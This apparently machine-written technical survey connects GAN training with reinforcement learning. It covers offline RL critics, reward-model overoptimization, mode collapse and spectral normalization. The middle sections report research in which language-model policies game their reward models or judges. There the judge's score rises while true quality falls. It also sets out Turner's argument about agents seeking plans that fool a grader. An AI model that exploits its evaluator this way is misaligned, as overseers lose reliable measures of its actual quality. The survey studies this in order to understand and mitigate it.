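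On D4RL, a benchmark of recorded control tasks where a score of 100 corresponds to expert performance, CQL mostly matched earlier methods on data from a single policy. Its advantage was much larger on data from a mixture of policies. On combined random and expert recordings of Hopper, CQL scored 110.5, while behavioral cloning scored 10.1.

### A discriminator that must satisfy the Bellman equation

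Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned the same penalty into an explicit game called ATAC. The policy leads and the critic follows. For each policy, the critic $f$ minimizes

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)]}_{\mathcal{L}(\pi,f)}+\beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)^2\big]}_{\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)}$$

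Here $f(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the policy's actions in state $s$, and $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so $\mathcal{E}$ measures how badly $f$ violates that equation on the data. The policy then maximizes $\mathcal{L}$. The critic searches for values that fit the recorded rewards but rank the policy below the behavior policy, which is whatever policy produced the data.

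At $\beta=0$, the critic ignores the rewards. If it can represent any function with a limited slope, it is a Wasserstein GAN discriminator, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded data. A positive $\beta$ excludes explanations that contradict the recorded rewards, so the policy can improve on the data, whereas an ordinary generator can only match it.

The learned policy is provably no worse than the behavior policy for every $\beta\ge0$. The policy's true value function $Q^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so its $\mathcal{E}$ is zero. By a known identity, $\mathcal{L}(\pi,Q^\pi)$ equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the policy's advantage in return over the behavior policy. The critic minimizes $\mathcal{L}+\beta\mathcal{E}$ and $Q^\pi$ is one of its options, so the resulting $\mathcal{L}$ can't exceed this scaled advantage. The policy maximizes $\mathcal{L}$, and copying the behavior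 policy would make $\mathcal{L}$ zero, so the maximum is at least zero. The learned policy's true advantage is therefore also at least zero.

This argument assumes unlimited data, a critic that can represent every policy's true values, and a policy that can reproduce the recorded behavior. Finite data adds an error term, which shrinks to zero as the dataset grows if $\beta$ grows more slowly than the number of recorded steps.

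Cheng and colleagues borrowed methods from GAN training to implement the game. The critic's learning rate is 1,000 times the actor's, and a limit on the size of the critic's weights keeps training stable, as in early Wasserstein GANs. The actor maximizes the output of only one of two critics. When it maximized the minimum of the two instead, as in SAC, the actor's loss oscillated between the critics at small $\beta$.

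The table gives D4RL scores from the end of training.

| Recordings | Behavior policy | Behavioral cloning | CQL | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium policy | 62.0 | 6.6 | 74.5 | 89.6 |
| Walker2d, replay buffer | 14.8 | 11.3 | 32.6 | 92.5 |
| Hopper, replay buffer | 14.9 | 11.8 | 48.6 | 102.5 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | −0.1 | 2.1 | 35.4 | 3.9 |
| Robot hand with a pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 53.1 |

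ATAC usually beat the other methods, often by a wide margin. Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor HalfCheetah result to a learning rate that was too low for that task. No offline method matched the human demonstrators, perhaps because the policy network could not represent their behavior, which would violate one of the proof's assumptions. ATAC's scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose $\beta$ for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, which a truly offline user cannot do. But in one Hopper experiment, ATAC beat the behavior policy for every $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, so $\beta$ may not need precise tuning.

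### What pessimism costs

Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimates because the policy avoids underrated actions, so those errors do not spread through later targets. But when the policy avoids a good action, the critic gets no new data to correct its low estimate. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats TD3's underestimation as a problem that needs its own correction.

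The drawback of pessimism is clearest when the agent can collect new data. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5 and a new one has an estimated value of 0.8, with an uncertainty of 0.4. A pessimistic agent subtracts the uncertainty, scores the new action at 0.4 and never tries it. An optimistic agent adds the uncertainty, scores the action at 1.2, tries it and soon learns its real value. Jin, Yang and Wang's penalty is the bonus that exploration methods add, with its sign reversed. Pessimism is therefore sensible when mistakes do serious harm or the data are fixed, but it can stop an agent from learning when the agent is free to experiment.

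Better estimates reduce the need for a penalty. Thrun and Schwartz suggested using several steps of real rewards before relying on an estimated value, which leaves less room for overestimation. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines multi-step targets with a conservative critic to correct the opposite problem, underestimation. The resulting estimates stay closer to the behavior policy's values, and the paper reports consistent gains over single-step methods on D4RL. It also uses the method to prepare policies for further online training.

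### When does more optimization make the policy worse?

The optimizer's curse alone does not make a policy worse. Suppose the true quality of answers and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring answer out of 10 has an average score of 2.18 and an average true quality of 1.09. Out of 100, these averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77, so the quality increases along with the overestimate.

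A few badly overrated answers change this. Suppose the reward model scores every answer correctly except one in a thousand, which has a quality of −2 but gets the highest possible score. Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers gives an average quality of 1.5 at $n=10$, 2.1 at $n=100$ and −0.1 at $n=1{,}000$. Sampling more answers improves quality at first, but eventually the one picked is almost always overrated.

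Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model played the role of the human and labeled data for smaller proxy reward models. They optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of that movement, the gold score followed

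$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of data.

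Later work found similar curves in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in quality more strongly than they support the exact formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the decline can begin before the first pass through the preference data ends.

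Rubrics do not stop a policy from exploiting its judge's errors either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached its best gold score on an unfamiliar test, 31.2%, around step 240. By step 600 the gold score had fallen, while the training judge's score had risen to 72%. On science questions the gold score fell by 22 points. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested models that read charts, a reward for the answer's format alone rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

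True quality often rises and then falls as optimization continues, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score is inaccurate but harmless, since it still ranks answers correctly. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall before rising, depending on the conditions. The effect of the errors depends on whether they favor the outputs that optimization makes more common.

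This also limits how much a second evaluator can help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with an accurate model, randomized data, and separate samples for choosing a treatment and evaluating it. The predicted benefit is large even though the real benefit is zero, because the chosen treatment lies where data are sparse and the model has the wrong form. Separate samples remove errors due to chance, but both estimates rely on the same wrong assumption. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes penalizing answers whose reward estimates are less trustworthy, as in offline learning. These penalties have the same problem, because it is hard to know where a neural network is wrong.

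According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), correcting these errors one at a time helps only with flaws the designer expects, and the policy can still exploit others. One such correction is to remove a reward model's preference for long answers.

### Should an agent aim at a grader's output at all?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that some designs make this problem needlessly hard. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he considers an agent whose goal is to find plans that a grader rates highly. The grader might be a model of a person who wants the agent to make diamonds. If the grader would mistakenly give an enormous rating to a plan that produces no diamonds, that plan meets the agent's goal better than one that does produce them. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so the grader would have to avoid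 such errors across a vast space of plans, which Turner thinks is unachievable.

His alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves. It still evaluates plans, and its evaluations can still be wrong. But a plan rated highly only because of an error produces no diamonds, so this agent, unlike one that values the rating, has a reason to avoid such plans and to distrust suspiciously high ratings.

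One reply is that any capable agent must compare plans and choose those it rates highly, so it optimizes against some internal grader anyway. Turner agrees that planning is unavoidable, but he objects to making the rating the goal of the search when the agent could use it as a fallible guide to something else.

Critics also object that the alternative assumes the hardest part is already done, since nobody knows how to give an agent exactly the right values. An agent with slightly wrong values may do as much damage as one with a slightly wrong grader. And if the grader were a careful person's considered judgment, its ratings might be close enough to what the person wants. Turner's side answers that the two cases are not symmetrical, because an agent that perfectly understands diamonds and wants them would make diamonds, while a grader with the same understanding and desire can still be fooled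 by an agent that searches for ways to fool it.

Another objection is that an agent that avoids fooling itself still judges errors by its own standards, so it may think a plan is clever when its designers would call it an exploit. The agent would then still be in conflict with its designers, even though it sees no conflict within itself. Some critics add that the argument is strongest against a fixed grader and weaker against one that improves as the agent does.

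The experiments on critics and reward models do not settle this debate, because they concern training and not what a trained agent wants. A DDPG actor has no representation of its critic and moves towards overrated actions because the gradient points there. If a learned judge supplied the reward for an agent that ends up valuing diamonds, the agent's training would still have favored whatever the judge overrated. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, argues that a model is more likely to exploit a helper system that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with its goal, such as a tool that only inspects it.

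## What do generators do with what the evaluator cannot see?

An evaluator can mislead a model by overrating bad outputs, or give it almost no signal about a flaw. In GANs, this lack of signal causes two problems. One is mode collapse, in which the generator omits whole kinds of sample and the discriminator's gradients do nothing to bring them back. The other is a blind spot, a difference between real and generated samples that the discriminator barely detects, so training does little to remove it.

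### Grading one sample at a time

Ordinary generator updates push samples towards the point the discriminator scores highest. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explains why the samples can get stuck together there. The discriminator scores each sample separately, so nothing in its gradients pushes samples apart. Once samples coincide, they receive identical gradients, and gradient descent cannot separate them. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, but this only moves the whole clump somewhere else.

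The discriminator can detect that a kind of sample is missing, but its scores may not help the generator learn to produce it. If a generator produces only cats, the best discriminator gives real dogs a score of 1. But a pathwise gradient uses the slope of the score at the samples the generator already produces, and a high score for dogs need not change the slope around the cats.

Salimans and colleagues' remedy, minibatch discrimination, gives the discriminator information about the rest of the batch. An extra layer measures the distance $d$ between the features of each pair of samples and converts it to a similarity, $e^{-d}$. The similarity is 1 for identical samples and about 0.05 for samples 3 units apart. The discriminator still classifies each sample individually, but it also receives that sample's total similarity to the others, which is high when the generator produces near-copies.

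*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler method called packing. The discriminator receives a group of samples, either all real or all generated, and gives the group one label. Suppose real images are half cats and half dogs, and the generator produces only cats. The best discriminator is right 75% of the time on single images, 87.5% on pairs and about 97% on groups of four, because a larger real group is less likely to contain only cats.

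Lin and colleagues tested both methods on the kind of three-digit images Metz and colleagues had used for unrolled GANs. The table shows how many of the 1,000 digit combinations appeared.

| Method | Standard networks | Small networks, discriminator 1/4 of generator's size | Small networks, discriminator 1/2 of generator's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 79 | 79 | 488 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 264 | 837 |
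| Packing, groups of 2 | 1,000 | 485 | 841 |
| Packing, groups of 4 | 1,000 | 667 | 820 |

Packing helped in every setting and added few parameters to the discriminator. Minibatch discrimination helped the small networks, but with the standard networks it gave worse results than using no remedy. There it increased the discriminator from about 4 million parameters to 48 million and made training unstable.

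### Stuck behind a single boundary

*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) explains collapse through the shape of the generator's loss. A classic discriminator separates all real samples from all generated ones with a single decision boundary. The generator moves its samples just across the boundary, and the discriminator moves the boundary back. While this repeats, the generated samples can stay near one real point.

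The smallest example has two real points, two generated points, and a discriminator that always gives its best response. The generator tries to lower the loss. The last column is for a paired loss, which compares each generated point with a real partner.

| Position of the generated points | Classic loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both away from the real points | 0 | 0 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
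| One on its real partner, the other elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| One on each real point | −0.693 | −0.693 |

To escape collapse, one of the generated points has to leave the real point they share and cross the empty space to the other real point. This raises the classic loss from −0.477 to −0.347 before it can fall to −0.693, so small downhill steps never reach the lower value. Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming that the generator can gradually transfer probability directly from one real point to the other, which lowers the loss all the way.

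With $n$ real points, Sun and colleagues proved that the classic loss has $n^n-n!$ such traps, or almost 10 billion for ten points. The paired loss has none. A generated point can leave the shared point without raising the loss, and from any starting arrangement there is a path to a perfect match along which the loss never rises. They caution that training may not follow this path.

Another experiment used neural networks and data in two clusters. With the classic loss, the discriminator's loss settled near 0.48, which is the collapse value with its sign reversed, while the generated points were in one cluster. With the paired loss, training also collapsed briefly but escaped in about 800 steps, roughly three times as fast.

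This is good evidence that the trap occurs in practice, but other mechanisms can also cause collapse. *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (2022) finds stable arrangements in which too many generated points gather near one real point. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) shows that collapse in toy models can result from a discriminator with abrupt changes in slope or from finite step sizes. It describes the cause of collapse in practice as a mystery.

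### Comparing each fake with a real sample

The paired loss is a form of the relativistic loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, introduced for other reasons. If $C$ is the discriminator's raw score, the discriminator minimizes

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x_{\text{real}})-C(x_{\text{fake}}))}}$$

and the generator minimizes the same expression with the two samples swapped. This is also the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models, with the real sample always as the preferred answer.

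Jolicoeur-Martineau wanted the discriminator to keep learning from real data. In the classic loss, a real sample's gradient has weight $1-D(x)$, which nears zero once the discriminator confidently recognizes real samples, so the discriminator then learns mostly from fakes. In the relativistic loss, the real and fake samples in a pair always have the same weight.

Sun and colleagues' proof supports this loss less strongly than it appears to, because it fixes which real sample each generated sample is compared with, while training usually pairs them at random. If the loss in the two-point example is averaged over all possible pairs, it rises from −0.347 when both generated points sit on the same real point to −0.173 after one leaves, so the trap returns.

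The case for the relativistic loss therefore rests mainly on experiments. Sun and colleagues found that the loss lowered FID from 49.1 to 33.8 on CIFAR-10. The gain shrank to about one point when they added spectral normalization, which limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change. On a second dataset, again without spectral normalization, the loss did slightly worse.

Huang and colleagues combined it with gradient penalties in R3GAN. They used the same test with 1,000 digit combinations to compare the loss functions on a small network:

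| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Diverged | 693 combinations |
| Relativistic | Diverged | 1,000 combinations |

With both penalties, the relativistic loss recovered the combinations that the classic loss missed. StyleGAN's usual remedy for missing modes gives the discriminator a measure of how much the samples in a batch vary. In an earlier experiment with a different model, this remedy raised coverage only from 857 to 881 modes.

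R3GAN's better FID than StyleGAN2 on faces comes mostly from its modern networks. In shorter runs with networks of roughly equal size, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52, and removing its special tricks raised this to 12.46. The new loss then lowered it to 11.65, and the modern networks lowered it to 7.05.

R3GAN's faces were also more varied than StyleGAN2's. Its recall, an estimate of how much of the real data's range a generator covers, was 0.49 against StyleGAN2's 0.43. FID does not always reflect such differences. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but a lower recall (0.47 against 0.57). StyleGAN-XL's discriminator and FID both use a network trained on ImageNet, and Huang and colleagues note that this overlap can improve FID without making images look better to people.

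### How much variety can a discriminator check?

A discriminator that is too small can miss a lack of variety even when it is perfectly trained. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a discriminator with $p$ parameters cannot distinguish a varied distribution from a fixed set of roughly $p/\epsilon^2$ samples, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest difference that counts. A generator could therefore do well against the discriminator while producing only a limited set of images.

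Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to look for this problem. A group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday, although there are 365 possible dates. Similarly, if a batch of $s$ images probably contains a duplicate, the generator can produce only about $s^2$ distinct images.

Software picked the 20 most similar pairs from each batch of generated images, and people checked them for duplicates. With DCGAN, an early image GAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time. This suggests the generator could produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in the training data. The duplicates did not closely match any training photograph, so the generator had not simply memorized them. In a rough further test, variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's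 size before leveling off.

Lin and colleagues used the same method to test packing. With their smallest discriminator, every batch of 1,024 faces from the plain GAN contained a duplicate, compared with a third of the batches from the packed version. The two discriminators were almost equal in size, so the discriminator's input matters as well as its size. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) shows that, in theory, a discriminator of limited size can rule out serious mode dropping if it is designed for the particular kind of generator.

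### A blind spot that forms during training

A discriminator can also have a blind spot because it always examines images in the same way. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) studies this in a text-to-image GAN. The generator starts as a copy of SDXL, a diffusion model that builds an image over many steps, and learns to produce one in a single step. Its only training signal comes from a discriminator that also learns from 500,000 real images.

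The discriminator first passes each image through DINOv3, a frozen vision network. A random linear mixing then combines the resulting features across channels, neighboring positions and network layers, and trainable layers score the mixed features. Projected GAN, an earlier design, introduced the mixing to stop the discriminator from relying on a few dominant features. It samples the mixing weights once and keeps them fixed throughout training.

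With fixed mixing, image quality improved quickly, then fluctuated and slowly declined. The discriminator's margin, its average score for real images minus its average for generated ones, stayed high and almost constant, so it did not show the decline.

In one of two tests on saved checkpoints of the model, Li and colleagues replaced the original mixing with eight new random mixings. At all six checkpoints, the margin was about 5 with the original mixing and about 0 with the new ones, so the trained layers worked only with the original. This alone is weak evidence of a blind spot, since most networks would fail if someone scrambled their inputs.

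The other test is more informative because it trained a new linear classifier for each mixing. From about step 2,500, real and generated images were harder to tell apart through the original mixing than through fresh ones, especially in features from the early layers. The generator had learned to remove the differences that showed up best through the mixing used in training.

A simplified linear model shows how this can happen. Let $\delta$ be the gap between real and generated features and $M$ the mixing, and suppose that the generator reduces $\tfrac12\|M\delta\|^2$ by gradient descent. If $M$ multiplies the gap in some direction by a gain $\lambda$, that part of the gap shrinks as

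$$\delta(t)=\delta(0)\,e^{-\lambda^2t}$$

A gap with a gain of 0.1 shrinks by less than 5% in the time a gap with a gain of 1 shrinks by 99%. Li and colleagues estimate that about 12% of directions in the main part of their mixing have a gain below a tenth of the median. The discriminator can still detect differences in these directions, but training corrects them very slowly.

They remedy this by drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps and keeping everything else. A direction with a low gain under one mixing will probably have a higher gain under another. The margin drops to about zero after each redraw and recovers as the trainable layers adapt.

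They also changed the gradient penalty. The discriminator gives each image many local scores, and the usual penalty limits only the slope of their average, so steep slopes in opposite directions can cancel out and go unpenalized. The new penalty limits the slope of every score. The table gives the best FID from each run.

| Mixing | Usual penalty | Penalty on every score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 14.54 | 13.62 |
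| Redrawn every 5,000 steps | 12.08 | 11.03 |

Redrawing lowered FID by about 2.5 points with either penalty and prevented the late decline. Redrawing every 2,000 or 10,000 steps gave similar best scores. The discriminator's memorization of its training images is unlikely to be the main cause, because two common remedies for it that randomly alter the images lowered the fixed-mixing score only to 14.46 and 14.38.

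This comparison is strong evidence that keeping one mixing harmed training. The explanation is less certain, because the linear model predicts only that some gaps persist. Li and colleagues treat the idea that these gaps make images worse as a hypothesis.

The final model's FID of 11.03 was better than SDXL's 19.29, even though SDXL takes many steps per image. A one-step version of a second diffusion model, SD3.5-M, scored 13.73, compared with 18.01 for the 40-step original. However, several competing methods did better on automated measures of human preference. FID may also favor ROAD because its discriminator directly trains the generator to produce images that resemble real photographs.

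### Why policies narrow without a blind spot

A policy can lose variety even when its evaluator scores every output correctly. The expected reward is $\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward. This is a weighted average, so no mixture of outputs can have a higher expected reward than always choosing the best one. As training concentrates the policy on fewer outputs, its entropy falls towards zero, which researchers call entropy collapse.

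*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that policies often narrow even when several outcomes earn equal rewards, and compares this with mode collapse in GANs. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% and a wrong answer 40%. It has one adjustable parameter per answer and follows the exact policy gradient in small steps. The gradient for each correct answer is proportional to its current probability, so the more common one gains faster. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the more common correct answer has risen to 88% and the other has fallen to 11%.

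An entropy bonus adds $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy to the objective. The best policy then gives each output a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so the two correct answers become equally likely. A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ instead keeps their original ratio of two to one, because both earn the same reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that a KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a term that favors the original model's likely outputs. It also proves that every output the original model could produce keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. This is a weak guarantee of variety, because with a penalty weight of $\beta=0.1$, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an output's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites work by Eysenbach and Levine showing that entropy bonuses may also fail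 to prevent collapse when a policy becomes confident in a poor solution.

Stronger regularization can also reduce accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a larger KL penalty delayed collapse in training on mathematics but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's method of varying the prompts. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the penalty helps when the original model is already capable but can hold back a weak one.

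*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows how much this depends on the task. It compares a KL penalty with replay, which keeps training a small language model on correct solutions it has already found, and counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct.

| Task | Method | Diversity score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, $\beta=0.3$ | 0.931 | 82.5% |
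| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty, $\beta=0.3$ | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the original model was already varied, with a diversity score of 0.91, and the penalty preserved that variety. On MathIR, the same penalty kept somewhat more variety than replay but prevented most of the learning.

The closest counterpart to minibatch discrimination is a term that compares a policy's outputs with one another. *ProteinZero* (2025), which trains a model to design proteins, measures how far apart the model's outputs lie in a learned feature space. Using this measure as a separate regularizer preserved the proteins' stability and structural accuracy, while including it in the reward made the results much worse.

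### When a narrow output is optimal

A generator trained on varied data can never do better against a perfect discriminator by leaving out some of that data. But a policy that always gives the one correct answer to a sum would not increase its reward by varying its answers. Better optimization can therefore bring a generator closer to the full range of its data while bringing a policy closer to a single output. Packing and minibatch discrimination help a generator meet its existing objective, whereas an entropy bonus changes the policy's objective, so someone has to decide how much reward to give up for variety.

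The right amount of variety depends on how people will use the policy. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems and another solves a different 30%. A policy that always uses the better method solves 60%, however many attempts it gets. A policy that picks one of the two at random for each attempt solves 45% on the first attempt but approaches 90% with repeated attempts. A reward that grades each answer separately favors the first policy, even if users will sample many answers and keep any that work.

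## Which GAN stabilizers have worked in reinforcement learning?

Several GAN stabilizers now improve reinforcement learning, as Pfau and Vinyals hoped in 2016, but often for different reasons than in GANs. Spectral normalization, one of the best-tested examples, is not in their table because GAN researchers introduced it in 2018.

### Spectral normalization of critics

Spectral normalization divides a layer's weight matrix $W$ by its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch the difference between two inputs. If every layer is normalized and uses a standard activation function such as ReLU, the slope of the network's output can't exceed 1.

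A steep critic passes large gradients to a DDPG or SAC actor. If each layer can triple the difference between two inputs, the critic's slope can reach 9 with two layers and 81 with four. In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) suspected that such exploding gradients made larger networks fail in actor-critic methods.

They gave a SAC-based agent deeper networks with skip connections and layer normalization, which rescales each example's features to a common mean and spread. On 15 simulated control tasks, this often reduced performance, sometimes catastrophically. Overfitting would have lowered the critic's loss on stored data. On the task they examined, the loss rose instead, and the actor's gradients grew and spiked. Spectral normalization of all but the first and last linear layers stabilized training. A DDPG agent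 gave similar results:

| Task | Small network | Large network | Large network with spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

Bjorck and colleagues provide strong evidence that spectral normalization can stabilize the training of large networks, but weaker evidence about why. They normalized the actor as well as the critic, and normalization also changes how a network's own parameters respond to training.

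### Smoother critics or better steps?

*Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) tested spectral normalization on agents that have no actor. DQN and C51 learn a value for each possible action in an Atari game and pick the action with the highest value, so no gradient passes through the critic into a policy. Applying spectral normalization only to the layer before the output still raised C51's mean score over 54 games from 779 to 1,073, where 100 is human level. Rainbow, which adds several other improvements to C51, scored 855. A few games dominate these means, but the medians rank the agents in the same order.

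Normalizing every layer hurt performance. A true value function can be steep, because the same move may be harmless at one moment and lose the game at the next. Gogianu and colleagues also measured the slopes of 2,400 networks trained on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. The normalized networks were often no smoother than the unnormalized ones, and smoothness was only weakly related to performance.

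They then left the network unnormalized and divided its gradients by the layers' largest singular values before passing them to the Adam optimizer. This matched the gains from spectral normalization on MinAtar. It also worked when they used the values from all hidden layers, whereas applying spectral normalization to all hidden layers prevented learning.

Adam divides a running average of the gradient, $m$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $v$, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. If $\rho$ is the product of the singular values and changes slowly, dividing the gradients by it gives

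$$\frac{m/\rho}{\sqrt{v}/\rho+\epsilon}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\rho\epsilon}$$

This effectively multiplies $\epsilon$ by $\rho$. Suppose $\epsilon=0.0001$ and $\rho$ grows from 1 to 10. For a parameter whose gradient is steadily 0.0001, the step shrinks from 0.5 to 0.09 times the learning rate. For a gradient of 0.1, the step barely changes. Spectral normalization therefore acts partly as a schedule that reduces the steps for parameters with small gradients as the weights grow.

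This explanation fits value learners better than Bjorck and colleagues' agents, because those agents' actors depend on the critic's slope. It may also apply to GANs. The thesis *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) found that spectral normalization keeps a discriminator away from regions with very small or very large gradients, and that its effect depends on the optimizer's settings.

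### Gradient penalties in imitation learning

Gogianu and colleagues carefully tuned a gradient penalty for value learners and found that it usually hurt performance and at best made no difference. Gradient penalties have been more useful in adversarial imitation learning, which has a real discriminator.

In *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, Blondé and Kalousis (2019) combined a GAIL-style discriminator with DDPG and penalized the discriminator's gradient to stabilize it. They also trained the discriminator on replayed data without apparent harm, although replay had failed in Pfau and Vinyals's GAN.

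In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020), the argument is that a limit on the learned reward's slope is necessary for this kind of method to work. The critic adds up rewards over time, so it can amplify a steep reward. Suppose the reward's slope is at most $L$, and one step of the environment and policy enlarges a difference by at most a factor $C$. The slope of the value is then at most

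$$L\left(1+\gamma C+(\gamma C)^2+\dots\right)=\frac{L}{1-\gamma C}\quad\text{if }\gamma C<1$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $C=1$, the value can be 100 times as steep as the reward. With $C=1.05$, the sum diverges, so a smooth reward does not guarantee a smooth value.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues tested the claim of necessity on a much larger scale in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks, drew dozens of settings at random for each agent, and compared the 95th percentile of performance for each choice. That percentile shows how well a technique can do after modest tuning of everything else.

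In experiments by Orsini and colleagues, spectral normalization was the best discriminator regularizer overall. Gradient penalties did slightly worse, matching dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overfitting that did not come from GAN research. On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well with no explicit regularizer. Those four included every task that Blondé and colleagues had used except one, which Orsini and colleagues left out as too simple.

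Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also limit slopes indirectly. This explains the unregularized agents less well, though they worked best with a very low discriminator learning rate, which may also keep the slope small. The experiments therefore show that an explicit penalty is unnecessary on easy tasks, but they do not show that the reward's slope is irrelevant.

Overfitting is a likely reason for these results. Each discriminator was trained on every twentieth step of only 11 demonstrations, or about 550 examples if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A discriminator can memorize that few examples and reject everything the policy does. Without a regularizer inside the network, the best discriminator learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, whereas GAN theory usually favors a fast discriminator. Regularization mattered more with human demonstrations,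 whose quirks Orsini and colleagues think are easier to memorize.

The penalty damps rotation in the Dirac-GAN, but that seems less important here. Pushing the slope towards 1 worked slightly better on most tasks than pushing it towards 0, although of the two, only pushing it towards 0 makes the Dirac-GAN converge.

### Why batch normalization left GANs and returned in critics

Batch normalization subtracts each feature's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Pfau and Vinyals considered it critical for scaling GANs to deep convolutional networks. But it makes each image's score depend on the other images in the batch. With two images and one feature, the normalized values are always 1 and −1, so a small change to one image leaves its score unchanged, but replacing the other image could reverse it.

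Batch normalization makes each image's score depend on the other images in the batch. This conflicts with gradient penalties, which limit how each score changes with its own image. WGAN-GP omits batch normalization from its discriminator for this reason, and the spread of gradient penalties made batch normalization less attractive in other discriminators.

Critics usually have no such penalty, but batch normalization causes them a different problem. Bhatt, Argus and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *CrossNorm* that a critic scores past actions from the replay buffer and also scores the current policy's actions to compute its training targets. If past actions average 0 and current ones average 1, normalizing each batch separately turns an action of 1 into 1 in the first batch and 0 in the second, so the critic gives the same action two different values.

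One solution is to normalize both batches together. On four simulated robots, DDPG learned nothing without target networks, but with joint normalization it trained stably without them and outperformed ordinary DDPG. In a separate test on recorded data, subtracting the joint average was enough to prevent divergence.

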